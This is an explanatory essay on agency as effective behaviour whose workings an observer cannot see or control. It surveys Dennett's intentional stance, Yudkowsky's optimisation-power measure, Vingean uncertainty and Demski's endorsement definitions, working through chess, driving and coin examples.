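# Agency as effective behaviour whose workings the observer cannot see or control

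## What does it mean to call agency effective behaviour whose workings are out of view?

Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean someone who acts on intentions. Economists mean a chooser with consistent preferences, or someone hired to act for another person. Programmers may mean any software that senses its surroundings and responds, and some biologists extend the word to every living thing, including bacteria. Agency is whatever an agent has that other things lack. No definition satisfies all these users, and even biologists don't all accept the same one, according to *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine essay on the dispute within biology.

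The fields disagree about which systems count as agents as well as how to define the term. A slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system, can find the shortest path to food in a maze, and when researchers cut that path it finds the next best. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how four disciplines would interpret this. A developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, a control theorist sees a minimal agent made of feedback loops, and a computer scientist sees optimisation with no true agent behind it. A cognitive scientist would probably not call the organism an agent, because it has no working memory and no representation of a goal.

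The two-part account is one proposal about what the uses of "agency" have in common. On this account, a system is an agent for a given observer when its behaviour is effective and part of what produces that behaviour is outside the observer's sight or control.

The observer is the person or program judging whether a system has agency, with whatever knowledge, computing power and means of intervening they have. The mechanism is the inner workings and intermediate steps that lead from the system's situation to its result. An observer has limited visibility when they cannot see, predict or explain some of the mechanism, and limited control when they cannot set or override some of the steps, whether or not those steps are visible.

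Effectiveness means reliably bringing about outcomes that rank high on some ordering, such as winning games or finding food. This requires more than having effects. Fire and wind have large effects, but Weissman, in *Agency*, does not count them as agents in the full sense because their action lacks intention, inhibition, and credit or blame. Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, a school of sociology, is much broader. According to Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025), it defines an actor as whatever makes a difference, which includes a hammer or a door closer. The two-part account is stricter than Latour's and looser than Weissman's, since it requires success but not intention.

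Almost any behaviour counts as effective under some ordering of outcomes. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, gave the weather the goal of reaching thermodynamic equilibrium, and by that standard a falling stone succeeds at reaching the ground. The word "reliably" has to exclude such cases. One test is whether the system gets round obstacles. A falling stone stops at a shelf placed under it, whereas a dog that wants to reach its master goes round a fence. Another commenter proposed that a system has a purpose only if it spends energy on the task, so a dog following its master has one and a bumper sticker following its car does not. Neither test is sharp. A proper measure needs a baseline probability distribution over outcomes to compare success against.

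Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came close to the two-part account in *The Society of Mind*. Its glossary defines an agency as a collection of parts judged by what they can accomplish as a whole, without regard to what each part does by itself. But Minsky's observer may know the parts and choose to ignore them, while the two-part account requires an observer who cannot see all the parts or cannot control them all.

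### Why two parts

A simpler account would explain agency by the observer's ignorance alone. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* proposes that, in many cases, agency reflects the observer's inability to explain and predict what something does. It gives the examples of video game characters, which seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them, and a misbehaving program, in which a user senses a hostile mind but its programmer sees a bug.

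The obvious objection is that nobody can predict a fair die, yet only some gamblers take it for an agent. The essay answers that "it will behave randomly" is itself a prediction, and that what matters is being unable to make any useful prediction at all. This answer works for dice, whose odds are known, but not for crackle on a bad telephone line, where the listener has no odds and still suspects no agent. Seeing something as an agent must therefore depend on more than unpredictability, and one critic of the essay mentioned success in passing: a judge looks at uncertainty about single moves "alongside the success of the move".

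Crossing the two ingredients gives four cases.

| | Observer cannot follow the steps | Observer can follow the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | A chess engine stronger than the observer | A chess program small enough to trace by hand |
| Not effective | A fair die | A falling stone |

By the two-part account, only the engine is an agent. The observer cannot predict the engine's next move or the die's next roll, but can correctly predict that the engine will win. Suppose the small program plays a single ending, king and rook against a lone king, with a handful of rules. It wins every time, but a person with a pencil can work out all its replies in advance. It is therefore not an agent for that person, although it may be one for a beginner playing against it.

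One critic of the LessWrong essay disagreed with that verdict. The critic had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles, and was willing to credit it with limited agency despite knowing exactly how it worked. The same critic found a flaw in the evidence from games. A competitive player had described beating friends whose habits were so regular that they felt like computer-controlled characters, and then hearing from a stronger player that he too played like a robot, "in a bad way". These opponents were predictably wrong, so the story varies both predictability and effectiveness at once. The rook-ending program is the better test because it is predictable and right.

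A defender can reply that the robot's author had slipped into the viewpoint of someone who had not read the code. That may be right, but the same reply could be used to dismiss any such counterexample, so it is weak without separate evidence that these slips occur.

### What the observer may not know

The die doesn't quite fit the table, because people understand well enough how it works but cannot predict it. "Cannot follow" can mean not knowing the actions, the mechanism, or why the actions succeed, and an observer can be ignorant of any one of these without being ignorant of the others.

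The people who wrote AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, know its code and training procedure but cannot foresee its next move against them. A villager who knows that swallows leave every autumn may have no idea how they navigate. Endgame tablebases, which list the best move for every chess position with only a few pieces left, show the third kind of ignorance. Programs build them by working backwards from checkmate, so the method is known, and anyone can look up the next move. Yet some of the wins run to hundreds of moves, and strong players often cannot say what a given move is for.

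Which systems count as agents depends on whether the observer must be unable to foresee the actions or can merely not know why they work. Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", in which the observer can predict a system's success but not its actions, concerns only the actions. If not knowing why a move works is also enough, a lookup table is an agent for almost everybody, which few people would accept. If only unforeseen actions count, the swallow shows no agency to the villager when it departs, because he sees it coming every year.

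### Sight and control

Seeing a mechanism and steering it are different powers. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), separated them in *The Machine with Input*, a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A machine has places of input, where an experimenter can enforce changes, and places of output, where the experimenter observes them. One of Ashby's examples is a machine whose state is a number *n* and which follows the rule

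*n′* = *n* + *a*

where *n′* is the next state and *a* is a parameter, a setting like the position of a lever. With *a* at 2 and a start at 10, the machine passes through 12, 14 and 16 by its own working. Moving the lever to 3 changes its way of working, and from then on it climbs in threes. Someone who knows the rule and can read the lever but not touch it has visibility without control. Someone with a hand on the lever and no knowledge of the rule has control without visibility.

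In ordinary cases, an observer can also see how something works without controlling it, or control it without seeing how it works. If a bakery publishes its plans to open a shop across the street from a competitor in March and sell bread at half price until June, the competitor can read every step but can't stop any of them. The operator of a remote-controlled digger, by contrast, chooses each movement of the arm without knowing which pump or valve carries it out. Minsky's *Glossary of Terms* describes a similar case, a "B-brain", which is a part of the brain that supervises another part without understanding how it works, as a manager might.

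A chess engine on the observer's own laptop suggests that something can be an agent even when the observer can control it. The observer can halt the engine or overrule any move, yet it remains the standard example of an opaque and effective opponent. Ordinary usage offers some evidence for the opposite view, since people call the rival bakery an agent and the digger a tool.

Under this account, effective behaviour counts as agency if the observer either cannot see its workings or cannot control them. The digger's valves are out of sight, but it is not an agent because its behaviour is not effective on its own. The operator supplies all the aim, and without one the digger would cut through a gas main as readily as dig a trench. The rook-ending program is a harder case. If it runs on a stranger's computer, an observer with a printout can see everything but change nothing, so the program counts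 as an agent. The table therefore holds only for an observer who can also intervene in the program's play. Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude the program, but it would also exclude the rival bakery.

### Three claims

A person who says that agency is effectiveness with hidden workings may be making a psychological claim, a practical claim or a constitutive claim.

The psychological claim is that people call a thing an agent, or feel that they are dealing with one, when it seems effective and they cannot see how it works or control it. Experiments can test this. The practical claim is that a model that mentions goals serves an observer in that position better than a model of the mechanism would. This can be tested by comparing the models' predictions and the effort needed to make them. The constitutive claim is that being an agent consists in standing in this relation to an observer,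 and that there is no further fact to discover.

The discussion under *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* contains all three claims, though the participants were mostly arguing about different ones. One commenter wanted to replace "is" with "can be usefully modeled as in some cases", which makes only the weaker, practical claim. Another accepted the psychological claim but used it against the constitutive one. This commenter argued that humans evolved to see agency in dangerous or unexpected things because a false alarm does less harm than a miss, and that this is a fault in how humans detect agency, not a feature of agency. The essay's author answered that there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency, which is the unqualified constitutive claim.

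Hallgren keeps to the practical claim that memory, goals and the rest are features of models, and that researchers choose them for predictive power, much as physicists choose between kinetic theory and thermodynamics. Hallgren takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. A model's predictive success does not establish what the slime mould is.

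Timaite and Castelle go further, holding that agency is an attribution which arises in social interaction and can vary with the observer. They cite a study in which chatbots seemed agentic to some human participants and not to others. That finding supports a psychological claim. To reach a claim about what agency is, they follow the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who replace the question of what agency "really" is with the question of when people treat things as agents. The new question may well be more fruitful, but answering it does not tell us what agency is. Their observers also differ in culture and in whom they hold to account, as well as in what they know, so even if their view is correct, it would not establish the two-part account.

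Many people resist the constitutive claim because of cases like the hare in Quanta Magazine's essay. The essayist insists that a hare running from a fox is really trying to escape, not just appearing to. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology quoted in the essay, calls for the same distinction between organisms that are agents and organisms that behave as if they were. The psychological and practical claims can be true whether or not the hare is really trying, but the constitutive claim is false if the hare's trying is a fact about the hare alone.

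### One word or several

Perhaps "agent" is several words with one spelling, and there is no single notion of agency to find. A thing could then be an agent in one sense and not in another without any puzzle. *The word agent is ambiguous* (2026) sorts agents by whom they serve and by how much leeway they have. An estate agent serves a client within narrow limits, a secret agent serves an organisation within wide ones, and a free agent serves nobody else. An estate agent who never sells a house is still an estate agent, so being an agent in that sense doesn't seem to require effectiveness. A thermostat senses and responds, which makes it an agent by the definitions in some AI textbooks, but not in the philosopher's sense, because it has no intentions.

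The dispute among biologists lends this view some support. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, told Quanta Magazine that the term "agency" gets its meaning from talk between people about intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to apply it where those are absent. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, finds the same gap in philosophy, where those who start from human intentional action have difficulty giving a positive account of anything simpler. That could mean that there are two concepts, or equally that philosophers were wrong to start from human intentional action.

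*We are confused about agency* takes a middle position. It compares agency to life, which takes many forms through different mechanisms but shares some principles and hard limits. It also expresses doubt that a neat general theory exists for agents with limited computing power. A critic replied that the same could have been said of biology before Darwin. The reply seems right on a limited point, that the lack of a known general theory today is weak evidence that none exists.

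A shared Latin root is not evidence for a core either. Better evidence would come from changing what observers can see or steer, in one field after another, and finding that their use of the word shifts in the same direction each time, even where the field's official definition mentions neither. A core should also predict who applies the word in disputed cases. For the slime mould, in Hallgren's telling, the two-part account does about as well as chance. The computer scientist, who reads the organism as an algorithm, withholds the word, as the account predicts, and the biologist, whose formula does not specify how local goals combine into the goal of the whole, applies it. But the control theorist has written a differential equation for every segment of the organism and still grants it minimal agency, while the cognitive scientist refuses because it lacks memory, not because its workings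 are transparent. Hallgren drew these portraits from each field's literature, not from working scientists' answers, so the result could change.

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, apply a harder test to the concept of agency in biology, and find that it explains nothing about organisms beyond what mechanisms and natural selection already explain. A common core should likewise explain something that the separate definitions do not. It might explain why people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works. If they also stop calling it an agent, the observer's limited view of its workings would explain why, while a list of unrelated senses would not.

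The usage hardest to reconcile with a common core of meaning comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, as a commenter on *The word agent is ambiguous* pointed out. In his obedience experiments, Milgram called people "agentic" when they saw themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. The experimenter had the most control over these people, so by the two-part account they should be, for the experimenter, the least like agents.

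## How can an observer expect success without knowing the steps?

The two-part account requires an observer who expects a system to succeed but cannot follow how it will. This combination is odd because people usually predict an outcome by working through the steps that lead to it. An astronomer, for example, predicts where Mars will be next year by calculating forward from where the planets are now.

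In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose local friend drives them to the airport. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but is confident, even before getting into the car, that they will reach the airport. The visitor would have made the same prediction if the friend had lived in another part of the city and taken entirely different turns.

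Other predictions also skip steps. If a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute, an observer can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the observer can use the same rule to work out which face shows after the thirty-seventh turn, whereas the visitor can predict the destination but none of the steps before it.

The visitor knows that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Knowing the city is a relation between the friend and the streets, and the visitor can be sure that it holds without knowing any street names.

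Several readers of the essay doubted that there was anything special about predicting an outcome without knowing the steps. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, although everybody knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. The best answer was that the pinball's ending follows from the odds at each bumper. Someone who knew how often the ball goes left or right at each one could work out that it reaches the hole without thinking about where it is heading. But someone who had only rough odds for each of a chess champion's moves could not work out that the champion will win unless they also knew that the champion is trying to win.

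A reader versed in control theory raised a harder case. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader concluded that every control system allows this sort of prediction and that there is no mystery in it. This seems right, and it fits the two-part account well enough. The temperature holds steady because the thermostat's actions vary with the circumstances, just as the friend's turns would vary with the starting point. But if unforeseen switching is enough for agency, the thermostat is a small agent even for the engineer who designed it, as long as the engineer cannot foresee the weather.

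In *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the same essay, a commenter proposed dropping the unpredictable steps and looking at the complexity of the system's algorithm instead. That would define agency by the algorithm alone, without reference to an observer. The airport case is interesting because the visitor predicts the result while knowing next to nothing about the friend's algorithm, and the proposal would lose this feature.

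### A stronger player and a random one

The visitor cannot predict the turns because they have no map. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and know the rules, and a weaker player lacks only the computing power to find the best move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how an observer becomes less confident about an opponent's exact actions, but more confident about how the game will end, as the opponent gets stronger.

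Vinge's Principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. The reasoning is that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The principle fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where most adults know the best reply to every move, so no opponent can surprise them by playing better.

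Confidence about the outcome is a real prediction, even when the observer can't foresee the steps, because the result can prove it wrong. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. A weak observer can only guess the best move, and so predicts the same move for either man in any given position. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the probability the observer gives to him winning, rather than drawing or losing.

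Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. On each turn, the observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its own move at random using those probabilities. An observer with no idea what Deep Blue will play might give each of twenty legal moves 5%. The observer then has the same expectations about each program's next move, but still thinks Deep Blue is much more likely to win.

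The observer should also respond differently to a surprising move depending on which program plays it. Suppose Deep Blue plays a move that the observer thought very unlikely. Deep Blue must have rated that move above all the others, including the one the observer thought best, so the move is probably good and the observer should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it was chosen at random and is probably bad, so the observer should expect to win sooner.

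This makes the two-part account better than unpredictability alone at distinguishing agents from noise. A fair die and a strong opponent are both hard to predict, but when the opponent makes a surprising move, the observer raises their estimate of its chances of winning.

An observer may not even need to know the goal. Arbital gives the example of people who find a giant alien machine. Metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power without waste would suggest that its builders were highly competent, even if nobody knew what the machine was for. An observer can recognise effectiveness at intermediate tasks, such as moving energy, without knowing the final aim.

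### Modelling someone who knows more

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, bases a notion of agency on this state of mind. In it, an observer, Bob, believes that an agent, Alice, knows everything he knows and possibly more. He need not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. Since he cannot predict her actions directly, he can narrow down what will happen only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. This is Vingean agency, which Demski calls one important notion of agency, though not necessarily the only one.

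Theories of rational choice usually describe an agent by its beliefs as well as its goals, but in this case the observer has little reason to keep a separate record of the agent's beliefs. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude directly that there is probably cheese on the left, without first reasoning that she thinks so and is generally right. Before she moves, his best estimate of her beliefs is his own. If he thinks it 60% likely that the cheese is on the left, then the probability he expects her to give it, averaged over what she might know, is also 60%.

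One critic suggested a case in which Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that time and space are relative, but he has no idea what this means and must keep using Newton's physics for his own predictions. Demski replied that Bob can also believe the sentence without understanding it, much as a car owner believes that wrenches are often useful without knowing which wrench the mechanic needs. Demski was less sure about a case where Alice covers a whiteboard with symbols that Bob cannot divide into statements. Bob might then predict that she will write a lot of betas, though he could not get that prediction from his own view of physics.

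A more common difficulty is that Bob may know something that Alice doesn't. Suppose Bob heard on the radio that a bridge closed this morning. If Alice hasn't heard and her route crosses the bridge, he should expect her to drive towards it, however clever she is. To predict this, he has to keep track of what she doesn't know. Most of the agents that people deal with are better informed than the observer on some matters and worse informed on others. Demski puts Vingean agency at one end of a spectrum and an Alice whom Bob can predict completely at the other. Whether that Alice still has any agency is a separate question.

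### Measuring success against a baseline

So far "effective" has meant only that the observer expects success. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on it. The measure needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, which is a probability distribution over those outcomes for the case in which nobody is steering. Optimisation power is then

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

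where P is the baseline probability. The answer is in bits, and each further bit means that the baseline chance of doing so well is half as large. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of someone who achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. The chance of doing at least that well is 2/8, so the score is 2 bits.

To apply this to the airport, suppose the drive has ten junctions with three options at each, and 6 of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes get the driver there in time. If the baseline driver picks a direction at random at every junction, a friend who arrives in time scores log₂(59,049/6), or about 13.3 bits. The baseline could instead be drivers new to the city who follow the road signs. If one in eight of them arrives in time, the same drive scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

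The score also depends on how outcomes are ordered. If the ordering ranks routes by speed, and not just by whether they arrive in time, a friend who takes the single fastest route scores 15.8 bits against random turning.

Both baselines are legitimate. Yudkowsky observes that people judging a problem take the obvious solutions for granted, including ones a chimpanzee or a snail could not find. They measure how far a solution goes beyond what they could do without effort. The baseline of drivers following signs likewise assumes ordinary competence. Measuring from such a baseline also explains how someone can call a machine stupid when it does far better than chance.

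A high score is not always evidence that an agent is at work, though Yudkowsky says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of it. A commenter on the essay gave a counterexample. Suppose you know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimiser, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening without one, because an optimiser would have done much better. To use the score as evidence, an observer must also estimate how well the supposed agent would probably do.

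The measure also has formal faults. *Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals* (2023) lists six requirements that a measure of this kind might satisfy, and Yudkowsky's satisfies three. The airport example shows one of the failures. A driver who does no better than the sign-followers arrives in time on one trip in eight, scoring 3 bits on each successful trip and 0 on the others. This driver averages 0.375 bits without improving on the baseline.

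Repairing every fault at once gains nothing, because any measure that satisfies all six requirements is just expected utility (the average value of the outcomes) on a new scale. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agency, proposed dropping the requirement that the score for a spread of outcomes be the average of the scores for each. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would do at least as well on average. The size of the change is given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The mediocre driver now scores zero, and the driver who always arrives still scores 3 bits. Like Yudkowsky's measure, Garrabrant's requires a baseline.

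One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that choosing the baseline was "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible baseline has to make tacos likelier in Berkeley. But how hard things are to get is roughly what the measure was supposed to reveal. Another commenter complained that an observer who knew everything would never find an optimiser, since no success would surprise them. The reply was that the baseline is what the observer would expect if there were no optimiser, not what the observer actually believes.

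Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, identifies that "if" as the weak point. The visitor's real beliefs already include a friend who knows the way. If we drew imaginary trips from those beliefs, the car would turn unpredictably at every junction and still arrive at the airport nearly every time, so the friend would score almost nothing against this distribution. To get 13.3 bits, the visitor has to imagine the same city and the same car without the competent driver, leaving everything else unchanged. That requires knowing which part of the world is the driver. A general procedure for building the baseline would therefore need some way of detecting agents first, so the observer can use the measure only to grade agents already found.

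In the discussion, one reader replied that people delete agents in this way all the time. To judge how competent a friend is, you imagine a typical person in the friend's place and compare. Demski agreed that this often works but doubted that anyone could formalize it without using an agent detector. The same reader gave a better reply with the example of someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and finds a grid of suburban houses. This person's expectations included no builders, so they can serve as the baseline without any deletion. Demski's objection therefore applies only to agents that the observer already expects, such as the driver.

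The reader also suggested averaging over every path the whole system might take, so that the agent's own path would hardly affect the average. But this average requires a probability for each path, and those probabilities are again a baseline. The reader accepted this and held that optimisation is meaningful only relative to some expectation.

### Copying someone else's answer

Demski's alternative works with the observer's honest beliefs without deleting anything. Its central idea is endorsement. You endorse a process when you would adopt its conclusions if you knew them.

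The simplest kind concerns beliefs. Alice has beliefs P₁ and Bob has beliefs P₂. Alice *belief-endorses* Bob about a statement X when

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = *p*") = *p*

The left side is Alice's probability for X, given that Bob's probability for X is *p*. The quotation marks are there because Bob's belief is an event in the world like any other to Alice, and she has to interpret some state of his brain or something he says as a probability.

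Suppose Alice and Bob both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and then Bob tosses it and peeks. Alice has not seen the coin, but she knows Bob's belief now depends on how it landed, so if she learned he was 99% sure of heads, she would be 99% sure too. She does not have to think him infallible. If the light were poor and he were only 80% sure, she would adopt 80%. She would not endorse his belief if she knew he exaggerates, so that coins he calls heads with 80% confidence land heads only 60% of the time. Bob has no reason to adopt Alice's 50%, because he has seen the coin.

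Choices need a different formula, because averaging them can destroy their meaning. If Bob has to choose among three doors and his average answer is 2, he may be sure of door 2 or have no idea at all. So Demski introduces a choice rule, C, by which an agent picks an action from a set A in the light of its beliefs and a goal. Alice *selection-endorses* Bob as pursuing a goal U₂ when

C₁(A | "C₂(A) = *a*") = *a*

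with both choices made for the sake of U₂, hers using her beliefs and his using his. In words, if Alice wanted what she takes Bob to want, and learned that he had picked *a*, she would pick *a* too. For example, the goal might be to name a factor of 8,051. Alice cannot do this in her head, but if she trusts Bob's arithmetic and he answers 83, she will answer 83 as well.

The formula for *control endorsement* is the same, but U₂ now depends on the state of the world as well as on the action. Whether turning left is a good idea depends on where the airport is, whereas 83 divides 8,051 whatever the state of the world. The visitor in the car control-endorses the friend, because someone who wanted to reach the airport and saw that the friend was turning left would turn left in the friend's place. Demski thinks that seeing something as an agent means control-endorsing it, and he offers this as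 a first formal sketch of Dennett's intentional stance.

Alice doesn't have to share the goal. She can control-endorse a chess opponent as trying to beat her, because if she were playing the opponent's side, she would gladly make the opponent's moves. Demski calls endorsement "absolute" only when the goal is Alice's own, so that she would be content for Bob to act on her behalf.

Alice does not have to be a perfect reasoner either. Demski's first version had her always pick the best possible action given her beliefs. This assumed that she had unlimited computing power, and such an Alice would fail to recognise agents with modest computing power, so he replaced it with the more general rule C.

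These definitions cover effectiveness well, but they don't require anything to be hidden. Someone who has worked out every reply of the rook-ending program, and sees that those replies win, would make the same moves and so control-endorses the program, although nothing about it is hidden from them. Demski's informal statement is stronger than his formula, since he writes that we perceive agency when something is better than us at doing something. To derive the two-part account from endorsement, one would have to add that Alice could not have named the action before learning it.

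The definitions also take the goal as given. A falling stone passes the test for the goal of being as low as possible, because someone with that goal would leave the stone where it lands. Endorsement needs a separate limit on which goals count, as "effective" did.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Belief endorsement has the same form as a principle philosophers call Reflection. Bas van Fraassen proposed it for a person's own future beliefs. If you knew that you would later be 70% confident of rain, you should be 70% confident now. Demski does not think this always holds, since nobody should defer in advance to the opinions they will have when drunk. He uses the formula to describe when one agent trusts another, not to say when it should.

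*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula is too strict even as a description of trust. It fails for "modest" experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the right ones to follow.

In one example, there are two possible worlds, *a* and *b*. In world *a* the expert is 70% confident of being in *a*, and in world *b* the expert is 40% confident of being in *a*. Suppose you know this and start out undecided between the two. If you then learn that the expert is 70% confident of *a*, under Reflection you should become 70% confident as well. But the expert is that confident only in world *a*, so you should be certain of *a*. You therefore cannot satisfy Reflection, although the expert is plainly worth listening to.

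Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning their own current opinion. This requirement is too weak. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and in each the expert gives 80% probability to the other. After learning their own opinion, the expert would identify the right world, so an undecided person can satisfy New Reflection while knowing that the expert's current opinion always favours the wrong one.

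Dorst and colleagues suggest that you defer to an expert when, for any decision, you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own. In the first example, there is an even bet on which world is real. The expert is 70% confident of *a* in world *a* and 60% confident of *b* in world *b*, and so bets correctly in both, while you could only guess. In the second example, the expert loses every bet, so you should make the decision yourself.

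They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t* too. The preference is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A commenter on *Meaning & Agency* recommended Total Trust to Demski as the notion he was looking for. That seems right for defining agency, because the visitor in the car can leave the driving to the driver without copying the driver's exact degree of confidence in each turn.

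Trust of this kind is usually limited to a subject. You defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. *Local Trust*, a later forum post, describes this as using the forecaster's probabilities for decisions that depend on the weather and your own for everything else. Dorst and colleagues find that local trust is not equivalent to Reflection, even when the expert has no self-doubt. On the two-part account, an observer can therefore see the same system as an agent in one domain but not in another. For example, they might see a chess engine as an agent only in chess, where its moves are worth copying.

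### Ranking experts by whom you would follow

Optimisation power comes in degrees, whereas Alice either endorses Bob or does not. Demski tries to recover degrees by asking what Alice would do after learning two people's choices. Suppose she endorses both Bob and Carol. If she would still follow Carol after learning Bob's choice, but would not follow Bob after learning Carol's, then she trusts Carol more. In general, Alice *conditionally endorses* W given V if she would do as W did after learning both their choices.

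Demski hoped this would put agents in a partial order. That requires transitivity, which means that if Y beats X and Z beats Y, then Z must beat X. He had not checked whether this held, and a reader found a counterexample.

There is a hidden fair coin, and you want to guess how it landed. Three informants each say 0 or 1.

- Y peeks at the coin and reports it correctly, except that Y gets it wrong a quarter of the time.
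- Z does the same but gets it wrong only one time in a hundred.
- X says 1 if Z has got it wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Given X and Y, you follow Y, because X alone provides no information about the coin. Given Y and Z, you follow Z. If their errors are independent, Z is 33 times as likely as Y to be correct when they disagree. Given X and Z, however, you don't always follow Z, even though you follow Y over X and Z over Y. One time in a hundred X is 1, which means that Z is wrong, so you choose the opposite of Z.

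Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether another definition could restore the order. The reader suspected that similar examples will exist whenever informants can carry information about one another, but thought that requiring them to be independent sounded too strong. The reader tentatively suggested a definition that sets aside what Alice learns about an informant from elsewhere and depends on whether she treats what the informant adds to it as the best information. X is useless alone but valuable next to Z, so X has no proper place on any single scale of competence. Comparisons still make sense between two informants who know nothing of each other's errors, and many everyday comparisons of skill are roughly like that.

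### Children and weaker players

If seeing an agent means seeing something you would copy, you should not see agency in anyone less competent than you. A commenter on *Meaning & Agency* objected that children are strongly agents, even though the commenter is better than they are at everything. Another commenter made the same point about chess. If Alice plays better than Bob, she will not endorse his moves, but Carol, who plays worse than Bob, may endorse all of them.

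Demski's first answer was that children surprise him often enough in pursuit of their own goals to count as agents by his definition. This works for a toddler who finds a new way to open a locked cupboard, but not for a child who looks for a toy in the wrong cupboard because someone moved the toy while the child was away. A parent who watched the toy being moved can predict the mistake and would not copy it, but still sees that the child is looking for the toy.

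His second answer was that an observer can judge from a smaller perspective, with less information, time or memory than the observer has. For example, if the observer leaves out the fact that someone moved the missing toy, the first cupboard is the right place to look. A strong chess player can similarly consider how a position looks to a pupil who sees only two moves ahead, and find the pupil's move sensible. Demski takes the same view of ants. He knows how they find the food in his kitchen, but it usually saves effort to ignore this and simply think that ants find the food.

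Another commenter proposed changing the available actions instead of the knowledge. A child may be clumsy at picking up a cup, but an adult who had to do it by choosing the angle of every joint in the child's arm, or the timing of each nerve signal, would do far worse. At that level of detail, the adult would do better by copying the child.

Both replies preserve the child's agency by changing the observer. The parent who knows where the toy is does not endorse the search, but an imaginary parent who knows less does. So a defender of Demski's definition has to say which imaginary observers count, because almost any regular process is worth following for an observer who knows little enough. For example, a lost walker who wants to reach the sea but doesn't know the way would do well to follow a stream. Demski suggests studying a range of perspectives, such as observers with different limits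 on their computing power. A system's agency could then be measured by how much an observer can know and still do well to copy it. By that measure, the pupil would have more agency than the stream only if the stream's course is easier to work out than the pupil's next move.

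## When does describing a goal predict better than describing a mechanism?

Demski's observer judges a system by whether its choices are worth copying. Dennett (1971) had earlier proposed a simpler test in *Intentional Systems*, based only on prediction. An observer should treat a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour and other methods are impractical.

Dennett describes a person playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. The player can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

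- From the *physical stance*, the player starts with the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, tracing the effects of each keystroke through the circuits until a reply comes out.
- From the *design stance*, the player assumes that every part does its job and follows the program's instructions.
- From the *intentional stance*, the player works out which move would be best for someone with the computer's goals and information, and expects that move.

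The physical stance could in principle predict a game-playing computer's moves, but nobody could finish the calculation. The design stance is quicker, but it fails if a part breaks. The intentional stance requires no knowledge of the parts or the program, but it also fails if the computer plays badly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) makes a similar comparison with an alarm clock. Anyone can predict from the outside when it will ring, as long as it works as designed, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics.

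An observer using the intentional stance assumes that a system has the beliefs it ought to have, given where it is and what it has been exposed to, and the desires it ought to have. The observer then works out what something with those beliefs and desires should do. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict, without knowing about its brain or training, that it will go towards the cheese.

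Predictions based on goals are often coarse. Dennett estimates that in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, and the player may not be able to narrow them down further. An observer cannot tell exactly which shares a trader will buy today, but may be confident about some that the trader won't buy.

Dennett's conditions for using the intentional stance come close to the two-part account, but they do not include control. He expects the stance to be useful when there is reason to think that a system's design is optimal, and when predicting the system from its design or physics looks impractical. Optimal design is a strong form of effectiveness, and the impracticality of the other stances is a kind of limited visibility. A competitor who has read the rival bakery's plans can use them to predict what it will do. Describing what the bakery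 wants adds little until something unplanned happens, such as an oven breaking down. If people see the bakery as an agent even while everything is going to plan, better prediction does not explain why.

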